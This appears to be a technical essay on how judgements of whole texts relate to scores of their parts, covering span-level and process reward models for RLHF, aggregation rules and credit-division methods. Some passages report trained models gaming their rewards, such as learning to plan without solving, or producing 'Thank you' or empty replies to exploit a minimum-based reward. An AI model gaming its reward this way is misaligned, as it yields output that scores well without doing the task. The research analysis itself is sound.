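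Some pairs of adjectives even reversed their order when the person's other traits changed. A self-confident person was usually more likable than a shy one, but not if both were malicious, perhaps because a confident person is more likely to act on malice. In a follow-up with 130 students, "aggressive and honest" beat "hesitant and honest", but "hesitant and rude" beat "aggressive and rude". Adding up a fixed value for each adjective can't reproduce these reversals, whatever rating scale is used. A confident tone could plausibly have the same effect in an AI response, making a correct answer better and a wrong one worse.

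### When less is better

A dilution effect occurs when adding a weaker item of the same kind reduces the effect of a stronger one, and it also occurs with negative events. *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* describes a model in which people respond to both the average and the total severity of events. Adding a mild misfortune to a severe one can reduce the overall impact, because it lowers the average a lot and raises the total only a little. Adding the same misfortune to other mild ones increases the overall impact.

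Hsee (1998) found that people can value a smaller or cheaper option more highly than a larger or more expensive one. People judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. They valued an overfilled 7-ounce serving of ice cream more than an underfilled 8-ounce serving. They also thought someone who gave a \$45 scarf was more generous than someone who gave a \$55 coat.

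Of these examples, the dinnerware is the closest to text. If the value of a set were the sum of its pieces' values, the broken pieces would need a negative value large enough to outweigh seven extra intact ones. But Hsee found that people valued the smaller set more only when they judged each set separately. When they saw the sets side by side, they preferred the larger one.

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) describe their replication of the effect as mostly successful. A conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), gives results for 403 participants. The effect sizes below are differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

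| Study | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Study 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Study 4 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

The less surprising half of the finding, that people prefer more when they compare the options directly, received weaker support.

People in RLHF usually compare responses side by side, so this kind of dilution may affect their choices less than it affects ratings of single responses. If two replies differ only by one weak sentence, a reader can see that the longer reply contains everything in the shorter one. This is harder when the replies share no text. The same sentence might therefore raise a reply's win rate in direct comparisons but lower its average rating, so span scores fitted to one kind of judgement may not fit the other.

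### Translations scored by their errors

Machine translation has the most developed system for scoring spans. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators compare a translation with the original, mark each span that contains an error, and record the type and severity of the error. A formula then adds up the penalties. In a widely used version, a minor error adds 1 point to the total, a major error adds 5, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation adds 25.

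Suppose the original text is "Never mix bleach with vinegar, even in a well-ventilated room." One translation leaves out "never", a major error. Another preserves the warning but contains five minor errors of style and grammar. Both have a penalty of 5, but a reader who needs the warning would be unlikely to call them equally good. The weights are a convention for turning marks into a score, so the tie isn't evidence that anyone likes the two translations equally.

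The penalties that MQM adds up also depend on context. The formula uses only the type and severity of each error, but the annotator decides both after reading the original and the surrounding text. If a translation calls the same part a "valve" in one sentence and a "tap" in the next, the second word may be an error only because of the first, so its penalty wouldn't carry over to another translation.

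The penalty for garbled passages also limits the sum, because annotators mark such a passage once instead of listing every error in it. Once a passage counts as garbled, further errors in it add nothing to the penalty, much as a second bad trait lowers our opinion of a person less when they already have one.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors as minor or major and then give the passage an overall score from 0 to 100 that isn't calculated from the marks. WMT, the main annual competition for translation systems, adopted ESA in 2024. Because the same person marks the errors and scores the passage, ESA data can be used to test directly whether people add up the errors. If they do, a second major error should lower the score by as much as the first. It should lower the score by less if they give extra weight to the worst part, as Birnbaum's students did.

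Even a close match between the sum and the overall score would somewhat overstate how well the sum predicts an ordinary reader's judgment. An annotator who has just marked three errors is likely to have them in mind when choosing the overall score, whereas an ordinary reader may barely notice two of them. Both schemes also record only errors, and a translation without errors can still be dull. AI responses have no original to match, so much of the difference between two good replies lies in what they do well.

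### Attributes of AI responses

Studies of AI responses have mostly related overall preferences to attributes such as correctness, clarity and detail. These are properties of the whole response, so a sum over them can fit preferences well without giving any sentence a fixed value. For example, a missing step makes a response less complete, but there is no span to mark.

The largest of these studies is Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They asked 21 language models to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs, and also to say which response had more of each of 87 attributes. They then predicted each model's choices with the formula

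$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(b + w_1d_1 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87}),$$

where $d_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. This is an additive model on the log-odds scale, with no terms for interactions. It predicted about 82% of the choices. Noise, missing attributes and interactions could all contribute to the remaining 18%.

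The models often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. Among 19 models without severe position bias, pairs that chose different winners agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner. Agreement was lower on some very important attributes, such as the correctness of the final answer (66.0% when the winners differed). Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern among seven human raters in 21 selected cases. The raters agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute judgements, but the sample is too small and selective to show how people generally combine attributes.

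Cao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about winners to different priorities. The fitted weights differed between models but were stable when estimated from different halves of the data. But stable weights don't rule out interactions, because even when features interact, their main effects are stable as long as the mix of responses stays the same.

A comparison with fine-tuning hints at what the additive formula leaves out. Cao and colleagues adapted four models to match reference labels from 17 datasets, either by fitting new attribute weights for each dataset or by fine-tuning the model itself. They used either 256 labels per dataset or all the training labels.

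| Model | Weights, 256 labels | Fine-tuning, 256 labels | Weights, all labels | Fine-tuning, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

The additive formula did better than fine-tuning on all four models when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the labels. Market researchers found the same trade-off between simple and flexible models in conjoint studies. Fine-tuning may have picked up interactions between attributes, but it may also have changed how the models judge each attribute, and these results can't separate the two effects.

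The weights also depended on the dataset. More verbose responses tended to win in the Nectar dataset but lose in PPE Best-of-K. This is evidence against giving a feature the same reward everywhere, but not against self-contained span scores, since those can depend on the prompt.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 7,960 conversations in which people rated two to four responses on a 100-point slider. An automatic classifier estimated how likely each response was to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and toxicity. Reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that the researchers multiplied them into one variable, which was the strongest predictor of a high rating. Multiplying them assumes that each quality matters more when the other is present, but the analysis can't test that assumption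 because it has no separate terms for the two.

They did test interactions with the prompt and with the person. People who wrote more toxic prompts gave higher ratings to toxic responses, and people who thought AI should reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity. But the main analyses did not test whether, say, compassion is worth more in a well-reasoned response than in a poorly reasoned one.

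The results for toxicity also depended on the measure. Across all conversations, a more toxic response had a lower rating on average but higher odds of being the top-rated option, with the other attributes held constant. So an attribute's weight can change sign between a model of ratings and a model of choices, even when the ratings and choices come from the same people using the same sliders.

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, used a more flexible model to study explanations of answers to mathematical and logical questions. They scored the explanations on 12 attributes and trained a set of decision trees to predict which explanations people preferred. Decision trees can represent interactions between attributes, such as length mattering only when an explanation is correct.

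Li and colleagues interpreted the trees with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the attributes. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the most influential. But for any model, even one full of interactions, SHAP shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, just as a finished response's score can always be divided among its spans. So we can't tell from the attribute rankings whether correctness and completeness contribute independently. Conciseness had a positive influence in some analyses and a negative one in others, depending on the dataset and on which language model scored the attributes.

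Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, studied how language models choose between numbers, baby names and names of fictional cities. They fitted a model in which each feature multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by a fixed amount. They avoided longer texts because the words in them interact in subtle ways, which makes it hard to tell what decided the choice.

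## What do reward models that score spans assume about the whole?

To learn span scores from preferences between whole responses, a developer has to choose an aggregation rule, such as a sum or a mean, so that the Bradley-Terry model can compare the results. The rule restricts the preference very little if the span scores can depend on context, so a developer who chooses the mean isn't necessarily assuming that people judge text by averaging its parts. Some methods also fit the scores with one rule and then train the language model with another.

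### Fitting the mean and training on the sum

Yin and colleagues do this, first cutting each response into segments. A token starts a new segment if it was hard to predict, which they measure by the entropy of a language model's next-token distribution at that point. The idea is that tokens are harder to predict at the start of a phrase than in the middle. With an entropy cutoff of at least 1.75, the segments average about three to seven words.

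The reward model reads the prompt and the text so far and gives each segment a score $r_t$. The score of a response with $T$ segments is the mean,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

and the difference between two means goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Yin and colleagues chose the mean after looking at examples in which the preferred response seemed better on average, and they advise choosing the rule separately for each task and dataset. They then train the language model with PPO to maximize the sum of the segment rewards, minus the usual drift penalty. Before summing, they normalize each segment's reward and divide it equally among its tokens.

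The table gives their results for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length.

| What receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Characters per answer (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9% | 25.1% | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Each sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Each segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
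| Each token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards also did best with Llama-3-8B. Their Arena-Hard win rate was 30.4%, compared with 26.0% for token rewards and 18.7% for whole-response rewards.

In two further runs, Yin and colleagues swapped the reward models. In the first, the policy received only the mean of the segment scores, at the end of each response. The win rates (27.2% and 30.9%) were almost the same as with an ordinary reward model, so the averaged scores seem about as accurate for complete responses as an ordinary model's scores. The benefit came from giving rewards segment by segment. In the second run, an ordinary reward model scored each segment. The win rates fell to 14.4% and 11.1%, worse than before training, and the answers shrank to 691 characters. This fits Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models are inaccurate on unfinished responses.

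A mean of segment scores can reproduce any response score, because each segment's score can depend on all the text before it. For example, in a response with $T$ segments, every segment could score 0 except the last, which would score $T$ times the value of the whole response. The success of the mean therefore isn't evidence that people judge responses by averaging over segments. Using the mean would be an assumption about preferences only if each segment's score depended on that segment alone.

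### When the mean and the sum disagree

Suppose one response has two spans that score 3 each and another has four spans that score 2 each. The first response has the higher mean (3 to 2) but the lower sum (6 to 8). A reward model fitted to means predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time, but a policy that maximizes the sum will learn to write the second.

Normalization removes part of this conflict. Yin and colleagues subtract a typical score from each segment's score and divide the result by a typical spread. If the typical score $m$ and the spread $s$ were the same everywhere, the total would be

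$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_t-m}{s} = \frac{T(\bar r-m)}{s}.$$

The total would then depend on the response's length multiplied by how far its mean score is above the typical score. The table uses $m=2$ and $s=1$.

| Response | Mean | Raw sum | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spans at 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Four spans at 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Six spans at 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 | 3 |
| Two spans at 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
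| Six spans at 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 | −3 |

The two-span response now beats the four-span one, as it should. But the response with six spans at 2.5 still beats the two-span response, despite a lower mean. Among the below-average responses, the shorter one scores higher despite its lower mean. Normalization removes the reward for adding typical text, but adding text that is slightly better than typical still raises the score.

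The normalizers also depend on a segment's relative position, $p=t/T$. Responses often open with greetings and other phrases that score low. Using the same average for every segment would penalize these phrases, and Yin and colleagues warn that this would produce an "impolite LM". They therefore fit the average score and the spread as linear functions of $\log p$.

This adjustment made a large difference on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 19.6% without normalization, 17.3% with one global average and 31.1% with the position-dependent version. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were closer, at 29.9%, 31.3% and 34.0%. The position-dependent version gave the shortest AlpacaEval answers of the three, though they were still slightly longer than with whole-response rewards.

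The adjustment also makes a segment's reward depend on how much text follows it, because the segment's relative position is unknown until the response ends. The third segment is near the end of a four-segment reply but near the start of a thirty-segment one, so the same text after the same beginning can receive a different reward. The normalized rewards are therefore no longer strictly prefix-dependent.

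How a segment's reward is assigned to its tokens can change the total. Dividing it equally preserves the sum, but giving every token the full amount multiplies it by the segment's length. When Yin and colleagues tried the latter, the Arena-Hard win rate fell to 23.0%. The total alone doesn't determine how well training works, however. Placing the whole reward on one token also preserves the sum, but this gave 39.1% on Arena-Hard and only 26.0% on AlpacaEval.

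### Weights that depend on the whole response

Instead of choosing fixed weights, a reward model can learn how much each span should count. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, do this for sentences. Their model gives each partial response a score $V$, and a sentence's reward is the change in that score:

$$\hat r_i = V(x,y_{1:i})-V(x,y_{1:i-1}), \qquad r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i \hat r_i.$$

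If all the weights were 1, the sum would telescope and leave an ordinary response-level model. So Qiu and colleagues set the weights with an attention mechanism, which compares a representation of the complete response with a representation of the text up to the end of each sentence. The more closely the two match, the more weight the sentence gets, and the weights sum to one.

On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better response in each of 2,985 pairs, this model beat a response-level model by 2.7% on average and by more than 4% on reasoning. All the models had the same training data.

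Because of the weights, a sentence's contribution depends on the sentences after it as well as those before it. Suppose a reply says not to mix bleach and vinegar and then mentions the chlorine gas. If the gas sentence has a reward of 2 and both sentences have equal weight, it contributes 1 to the total. Adding a warning at the end with the same weight as the others reduces that contribution to 0.67, even though the gas sentence and the text before it are unchanged. With enough freedom in the weights, the model can fit any score, so its higher accuracy is evidence that the network design is useful, but not evidence for any particular way of combining sentences.

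Qiu and colleagues also used the weighted rewards to train language models, and compared the models on AlpacaEval using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. After correcting for length, their method narrowly beat a model trained with response-level rewards, winning 51.4% of comparisons, and one that received the same weighted total only at the end, winning 53.4%. It won 59.5% against a model whose sentence rewards came from differences in an ordinary reward model's scores. Such differences can't change which policy is best, but they can make training worse if the scores of partial responses are unreliable.

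The idea of learned weights came from work on robots and simulated movement. The usual summed reward assumes that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action, and that all steps count equally. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions by letting each reward depend on the steps so far and each weight depend on the whole clip. In maze tasks, agents trained on human preferences averaged 49.4 with this method, 24.3 with an equally weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, and 20.2 with the usual sum. In robot-arm tasks, the method did only slightly better than the usual sum (74.7 compared with 72.8).

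However, Kim and colleagues trained the agent on the rewards without the weights, so it maximized a different total from the one they had fitted to people's choices. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one between the mean and the sum, and it evidently did little harm in the mazes.

*Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses span scores mainly to decide which text to learn from. The method starts a new segment wherever the token reward changes sharply, then trains only on segments whose reward has the same sign as the whole response's reward. For instance, a correctly quoted proverb shouldn't become less likely just because it appeared in a bad answer. In tests with human annotators and GPT-4, this method typically raised win rates by about 10%.

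In their analysis, segment length involves a trade-off. Longer segments blur differences between tokens, because every token gets its segment's reward instead of its own true reward. Shorter segments reduce this error but increase the total noise, because each segment's reward is noisy. The analysis assumes that each token has a true reward, but one of their own examples shows why it may not. The sentence "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect" is true as a whole, although its first clause is false. If that clause gets a negative score in a good response, the method masks it and trains the model only on the correction. Li and colleagues also report that step-by-step supervision was much less accurate than whole-response supervision on general tasks, especially those with long contexts or wordy text.

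### Asking people to mark the spans

People can also judge the spans directly. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in long answers to factual questions, then trained a separate reward model for each error type and combined the models' outputs using fixed weights.

| Type of error | Unit scored | Reward | Weight |
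|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole response | A number with no fixed range | 0.3 |

Missing information has no span, so it needed a score for the whole response. The other two reward models also read the whole response before scoring its parts, which lets them recognize repetition but makes their scores depend on context. Annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, though they agreed reasonably well about which sentences contained false facts.

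Human judges compared the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on whole-response preferences. They preferred the resulting model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The resulting model's answers also contained fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages. Annotation took about six minutes per question with either method.

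Wu and colleagues chose the weights themselves and never tested the weighted sum against preferences over whole responses. With these weights, a comma can determine whether padding raises or lowers the total reward. A true but irrelevant sentence gains 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for irrelevance, a net of 0.2. If the sentence contains a comma, it counts as two parts for relevance, and the total becomes −0.1. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 because the model copied large amounts of text from its sources.

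In a simpler experiment on toxic language, each sentence's reward was the change in a toxicity score. These rewards add up to the toxicity score of the whole text, so the total was the same as with one reward at the end. Even so, the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with a single reward. The gain came from the timing of the rewards and doesn't depend on how people judge text.

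Since then, direct labels have become common in mathematical reasoning, where a step is often clearly right or wrong. People labelled individual solution steps for PRM800K, a widely used dataset. Because such labels are expensive, some methods, such as *SCAN*, instead estimate a step's quality by sampling continuations from it. Others learn step scores from the correctness of the final answer alone.

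### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually from the problem and the steps so far. A developer again needs an aggregation rule to choose among several solutions. With the invented scores below, the third solution is best by the sum or the mean, the second by the product, and the first by the geometric mean or the minimum.

| Step scores | Sum | Mean | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
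|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Two steps at 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.2 | 9.1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The third solution almost certainly contains an error. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which scores reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean because one badly wrong premise can invalidate a whole solution.

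If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. A longer solution then deserves a lower score because it has more chances to go wrong. But deleting a step removes a factor below one, so the product can rise even if the deletion leaves a gap in the argument.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this effect with seven reward models on two sets of mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions per problem. Zheng replaced one candidate with a copy of another with a necessary step removed, and checked whether the selected solution changed. It changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of model and problem set, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was only one to two points for the Qwen reward model.

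The choice of rule had little effect on accuracy. With the Qwen model and unedited solutions, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of 500 harder problems, but the product's selections had the correct answer 372 times and the geometric mean's 369 times. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found differences of at most one point, averaged over its benchmarks, between using the product and using only the last step's score. Many solutions reach the same answer, so final-answer accuracy is weak evidence of which rule best measures the quality of the reasoning.

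If the scores are self-contained, each rule implies something different about preferences. The differences appear when two responses share a span and we replace it with the same new span in both, or when we add the same span to two responses of different lengths.

| Rule | Replacing a shared span (equal lengths) | Adding the same span (different lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Order stays the same | Order stays the same |
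| Mean | Order stays the same | Order can reverse |
| Product of positive scores | Order stays the same | Order stays the same |
| Minimum | Ties can appear or disappear, but the order can't reverse | Ties can appear or disappear, but the order can't reverse |

At a fixed length, the sum, mean and product of span scores all require preferential independence of every group of spans, along with the cancellation conditions. The product meets these conditions only if no score is zero. The minimum satisfies only a weaker form of independence, because when two responses share a very bad span, their minimum scores can be equal even if their other spans differ in quality.

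The rules differ further when a model is trained on expected reward. Summing span scores then requires indifference between any two gambles that give each span the same marginal distribution. Multiplying them doesn't, but it still requires that preferences between gambles over some spans stay the same whatever the other spans contain. None of these conditions has to hold if a span's score depends on the text before it, as it does in most process reward models.

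### Learning which step is the weakest

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) learn step scores from final answers, using the principle that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. They object that summing or averaging step scores gives every step equal credit, regardless of which one caused the failure. Their model estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution contains an error by step $t$. The obvious way to combine these probabilities is to take the largest.

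That rule failed in their preliminary experiments. The model learned to make useful predictions only at the last step, where it has the complete solution, and gave every earlier step a trivial value. As before, prefix-dependent scores allow this because a model can fit every final answer without locating any errors.

Their remedy is a softer maximum:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t p_t, \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

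Every step keeps some weight, so recognizing an error late now increases the loss. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step three and $\alpha=0.5$. If the model flags the error only at step five, $\hat p$ is 0.65. If it flags the error from step three onwards, $\hat p$ is 0.92, which is closer to the correct label of 1. Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough $\alpha$, the correct step labels are essentially the only ones that minimize the expected loss, provided that correct beginnings don't occur too much more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. This is a stronger result than a good fit to final answers, but it relies on the weakest-link principle. That principle suits a proof, which fails if one step is false, but not a letter of condolence, which can still succeed with one clumsy sentence.

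### When a sum of step rewards breaks training

The aggregation rule can make a very large difference in training, unlike in selection. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used its scores to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Training collapsed at step 25 when they summed the rewards.

In one example, the first three of a solution's nine steps only announced a plan. Those steps scored about 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the six steps that tried to carry out the plan scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. The total was 2.54 even though the answer was wrong, and stopping after the plan would have scored 2.71. Reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. This sum was positive for the three planning steps and negative for all the others, so training made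 planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to think about problems without solving them.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst score, and later steps get none. To implement this, they transform each step's reward $r_i$ into

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\,r_i$$

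and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For a small $\tau$, almost all the weight falls on the worst step, and the transformed rewards add up to roughly the minimum. A sum can thus represent the minimum, but only because each term depends on the whole response. In the example, all nine steps now get negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first mistake.

The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

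| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed (after 80 training steps) | About 30 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

The five scores listed for the minimum alone actually average 48.3, so training on the minimum did about as well as training on final answers. It reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. Most of the combined method's lead comes from a single benchmark, where it scored 82.5 and the minimum alone scored 60.0.

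Training on summed rewards doesn't always cause a collapse. Yin and colleagues also trained on a sum, after subtracting a typical score from each reward, and saw no collapse. In Cheng and colleagues' example, most of the total came from routine steps with scores near 1, so subtracting a typical score would have removed much of the incentive to produce more of them.

Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so a response with one high-scoring step and nothing else is hard to beat. In every run that relied only on step scores, the model eventually produced responses like this, including "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" and no text at all. This happened at training step 270 in the main experiment. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which reads from left to right, so its score for the first step can't reflect that nothing follows. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the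 problems greatly reduced this behavior, since an empty response can't contain a correct answer.

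## What is gained by dividing a finished response's score among its spans?

A developer can keep an ordinary reward model and divide each finished response's score among its spans, instead of learning scores for spans. This doesn't require people's preferences to be additive, because each response's shares only have to add up to that response's score.

Dividing the score among spans is meant to give a clearer training signal than a single score does. Suppose a response has 20 sentences, each good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal odds, and its score is their sum. If every sentence gets credit for the whole score, the other 19 sentences add noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4 to each sentence's own +1 or −1. When the first sentence is good, the total is still below average 32% of the time, and the update then makes that sentence less likely. Crediting each sentence with only its own value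 would remove this noise, but real responses don't come with such labels, so the credit has to come from the reward model.

### Four ways to divide a score

In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) give each token the change it causes in the reward model's score. This telescoping split needs no extra training. They trained three language models with PPO on Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers, and asked GPT-4 to compare each model with its version before PPO.

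| Base model | One reward at the end: wins, losses | RED: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

RED raised the reward model's score in all three cases, but by GPT-4's judgement it clearly helped only the oldest model. With the other two, it won more comparisons but also lost more, so the margin between wins and losses hardly changed.

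*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward model's score among a response's tokens in proportion to their attention weights, which measure how much the model's last layer draws on each token when it predicts the score. The reward model already computes these weights, so using them takes almost no extra computation. The table gives average rewards during training.

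| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Dividing the score equally among tokens gives no information about which tokens matter, yet it accounts for most of the gain in dialogue. It also kept training stable when the reviews were long, while runs with a single reward often failed. On AlpacaEval, the judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention shares to the standard one 69% of the time. Attention shares did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests, where LLaMA-7B on Nectar had an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO.

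Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the spans. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when blanks replace every span outside the group $S$, with $v=0$ for a response that is all blanks. In a response with $n$ spans, span $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

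A span's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it, over every possible order of adding the spans. A response with $n$ spans has $2^n$ groups of spans to score, so Cao and colleagues approximate the value and, for longer texts, use phrases or sentences as the spans. In their summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the results were similar.

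The average reward on test prompts rose from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for dialogue. Language-model judges preferred the results to those of standard RLHF 61.2% of the time for summaries and 56.3% for dialogue. Dividing the score equally gave an average reward of 6.17 in dialogue, lower than using a single reward. Chan and colleagues had found the opposite with much the same set-up, but they averaged over all of training, so equal shares may speed up learning without improving the final model.

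*S2T-RLHF* divides the score among sentences by a form of bargaining. It deletes up to three words from each sentence, one at a time, and records how the score and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) change. A regression on these changes gives each sentence an influence vector $g_i$, the direction in which a change of meaning would raise the score most. The method then looks for positive numbers $b_i$ such that

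$$u_i=\sum_j (g_i\cdot g_j)\,b_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_i b_i=1,$$

and gives sentence $i$ the share $u_i/\sum_j u_j$. If a $u_i$ is zero or negative, the method replaces it with a tiny positive number. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

GPT-4o-mini judged responses from a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy, and this method beat standard RLHF by 58.1% to 28.4%, attention shares by 50.9% to 31.8% and Shapley credit by 45.6% to 35.3%. In a separate test on five datasets, with a reward model as the judge, it beat standard RLHF on all five, Shapley credit on four and attention shares on three. Some of these margins were under one point.

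### What happens to an interaction

The table compares three two-sentence replies. The first explains how to reset a router in two steps and is worth 1 only if it contains both. The second mentions the toxic gas from bleach and vinegar twice, and either mention alone would earn a score of 1. The third has a good sentence worth 3, then a false one that lowers the score by 1, and neither sentence changes the other's value. The table assumes that the reward model scores partial text accurately, that it attends equally to both sentences, and that the sentences' influence vectors are at right angles.

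| Division | Both needed (score 1) | Either enough (score 1) | Good, then false (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (RED) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Attention | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| Shapley | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 3, −1 |
| Bargaining | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1.5, 0.5 |

Dividing a score among spans can make opposite interactions look identical. The Shapley value gives each of the two steps in the router instructions one half, though neither step has any value alone. It also gives each of the two mentions of the gas one half, though either mention alone would be worth the full point. The credits also don't carry over to other replies, since the first mention of the gas would receive 1 if the second were missing.

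In the last column, attention and bargaining both reward the false sentence because their shares can't be negative. When influence vectors are at right angles, $u_i$ is the length of $g_i$, which measures how strongly a sentence affects the score, in either direction. In training, *S2T-RLHF* applies the weights to the response's advantage (its score minus a baseline), so every token takes the sign of that advantage. Training therefore makes a false sentence more likely if the response scores above the baseline, and a good sentence less likely if the response scores below it.

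Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for attention. Shapley credit and RED can both penalize a bad span in a good response. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The word "moving" receives +4.0 and "sit" receives −1.8.

### When dividing the score changes what the model learns

If the credits add up to the original score for every finished response, each policy keeps the same expected total reward, so the training objective doesn't change. But the updates may not optimize that objective. PPO normally updates each span using only the rewards from that span onwards, assuming that a choice can't affect rewards the model has already received.

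This reasoning is valid for RED. Writing $R$ for the reward model's output on a partial response, the rewards from span $t$ onwards add up to

$$r(x,y)-R(x,y_{1:t-1}).$$

The second term is fixed before the model chooses span $t$, so the update still favours the choice that leads to the best complete response.

A span's Shapley credit depends on the spans after it, so a later choice can change an earlier span's credit. Suppose a reply has mentioned the toxic gas, and the model can either mention it again or stop. The score is 1 either way. The second mention receives a credit of ½ and stopping receives 0, so the update favours repetition. Repeating it also lowers the first mention's credit from 1 to ½, but the update for the second choice doesn't count that loss.

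If the judge dislikes repetition, dividing the score among spans can teach the model to give the worse reply. Suppose either mention of a point alone scores 1 and both together score 0.8. Each mention then receives 0.4, so repeating the point still earns more than stopping after the first mention, even though this lowers the total score.

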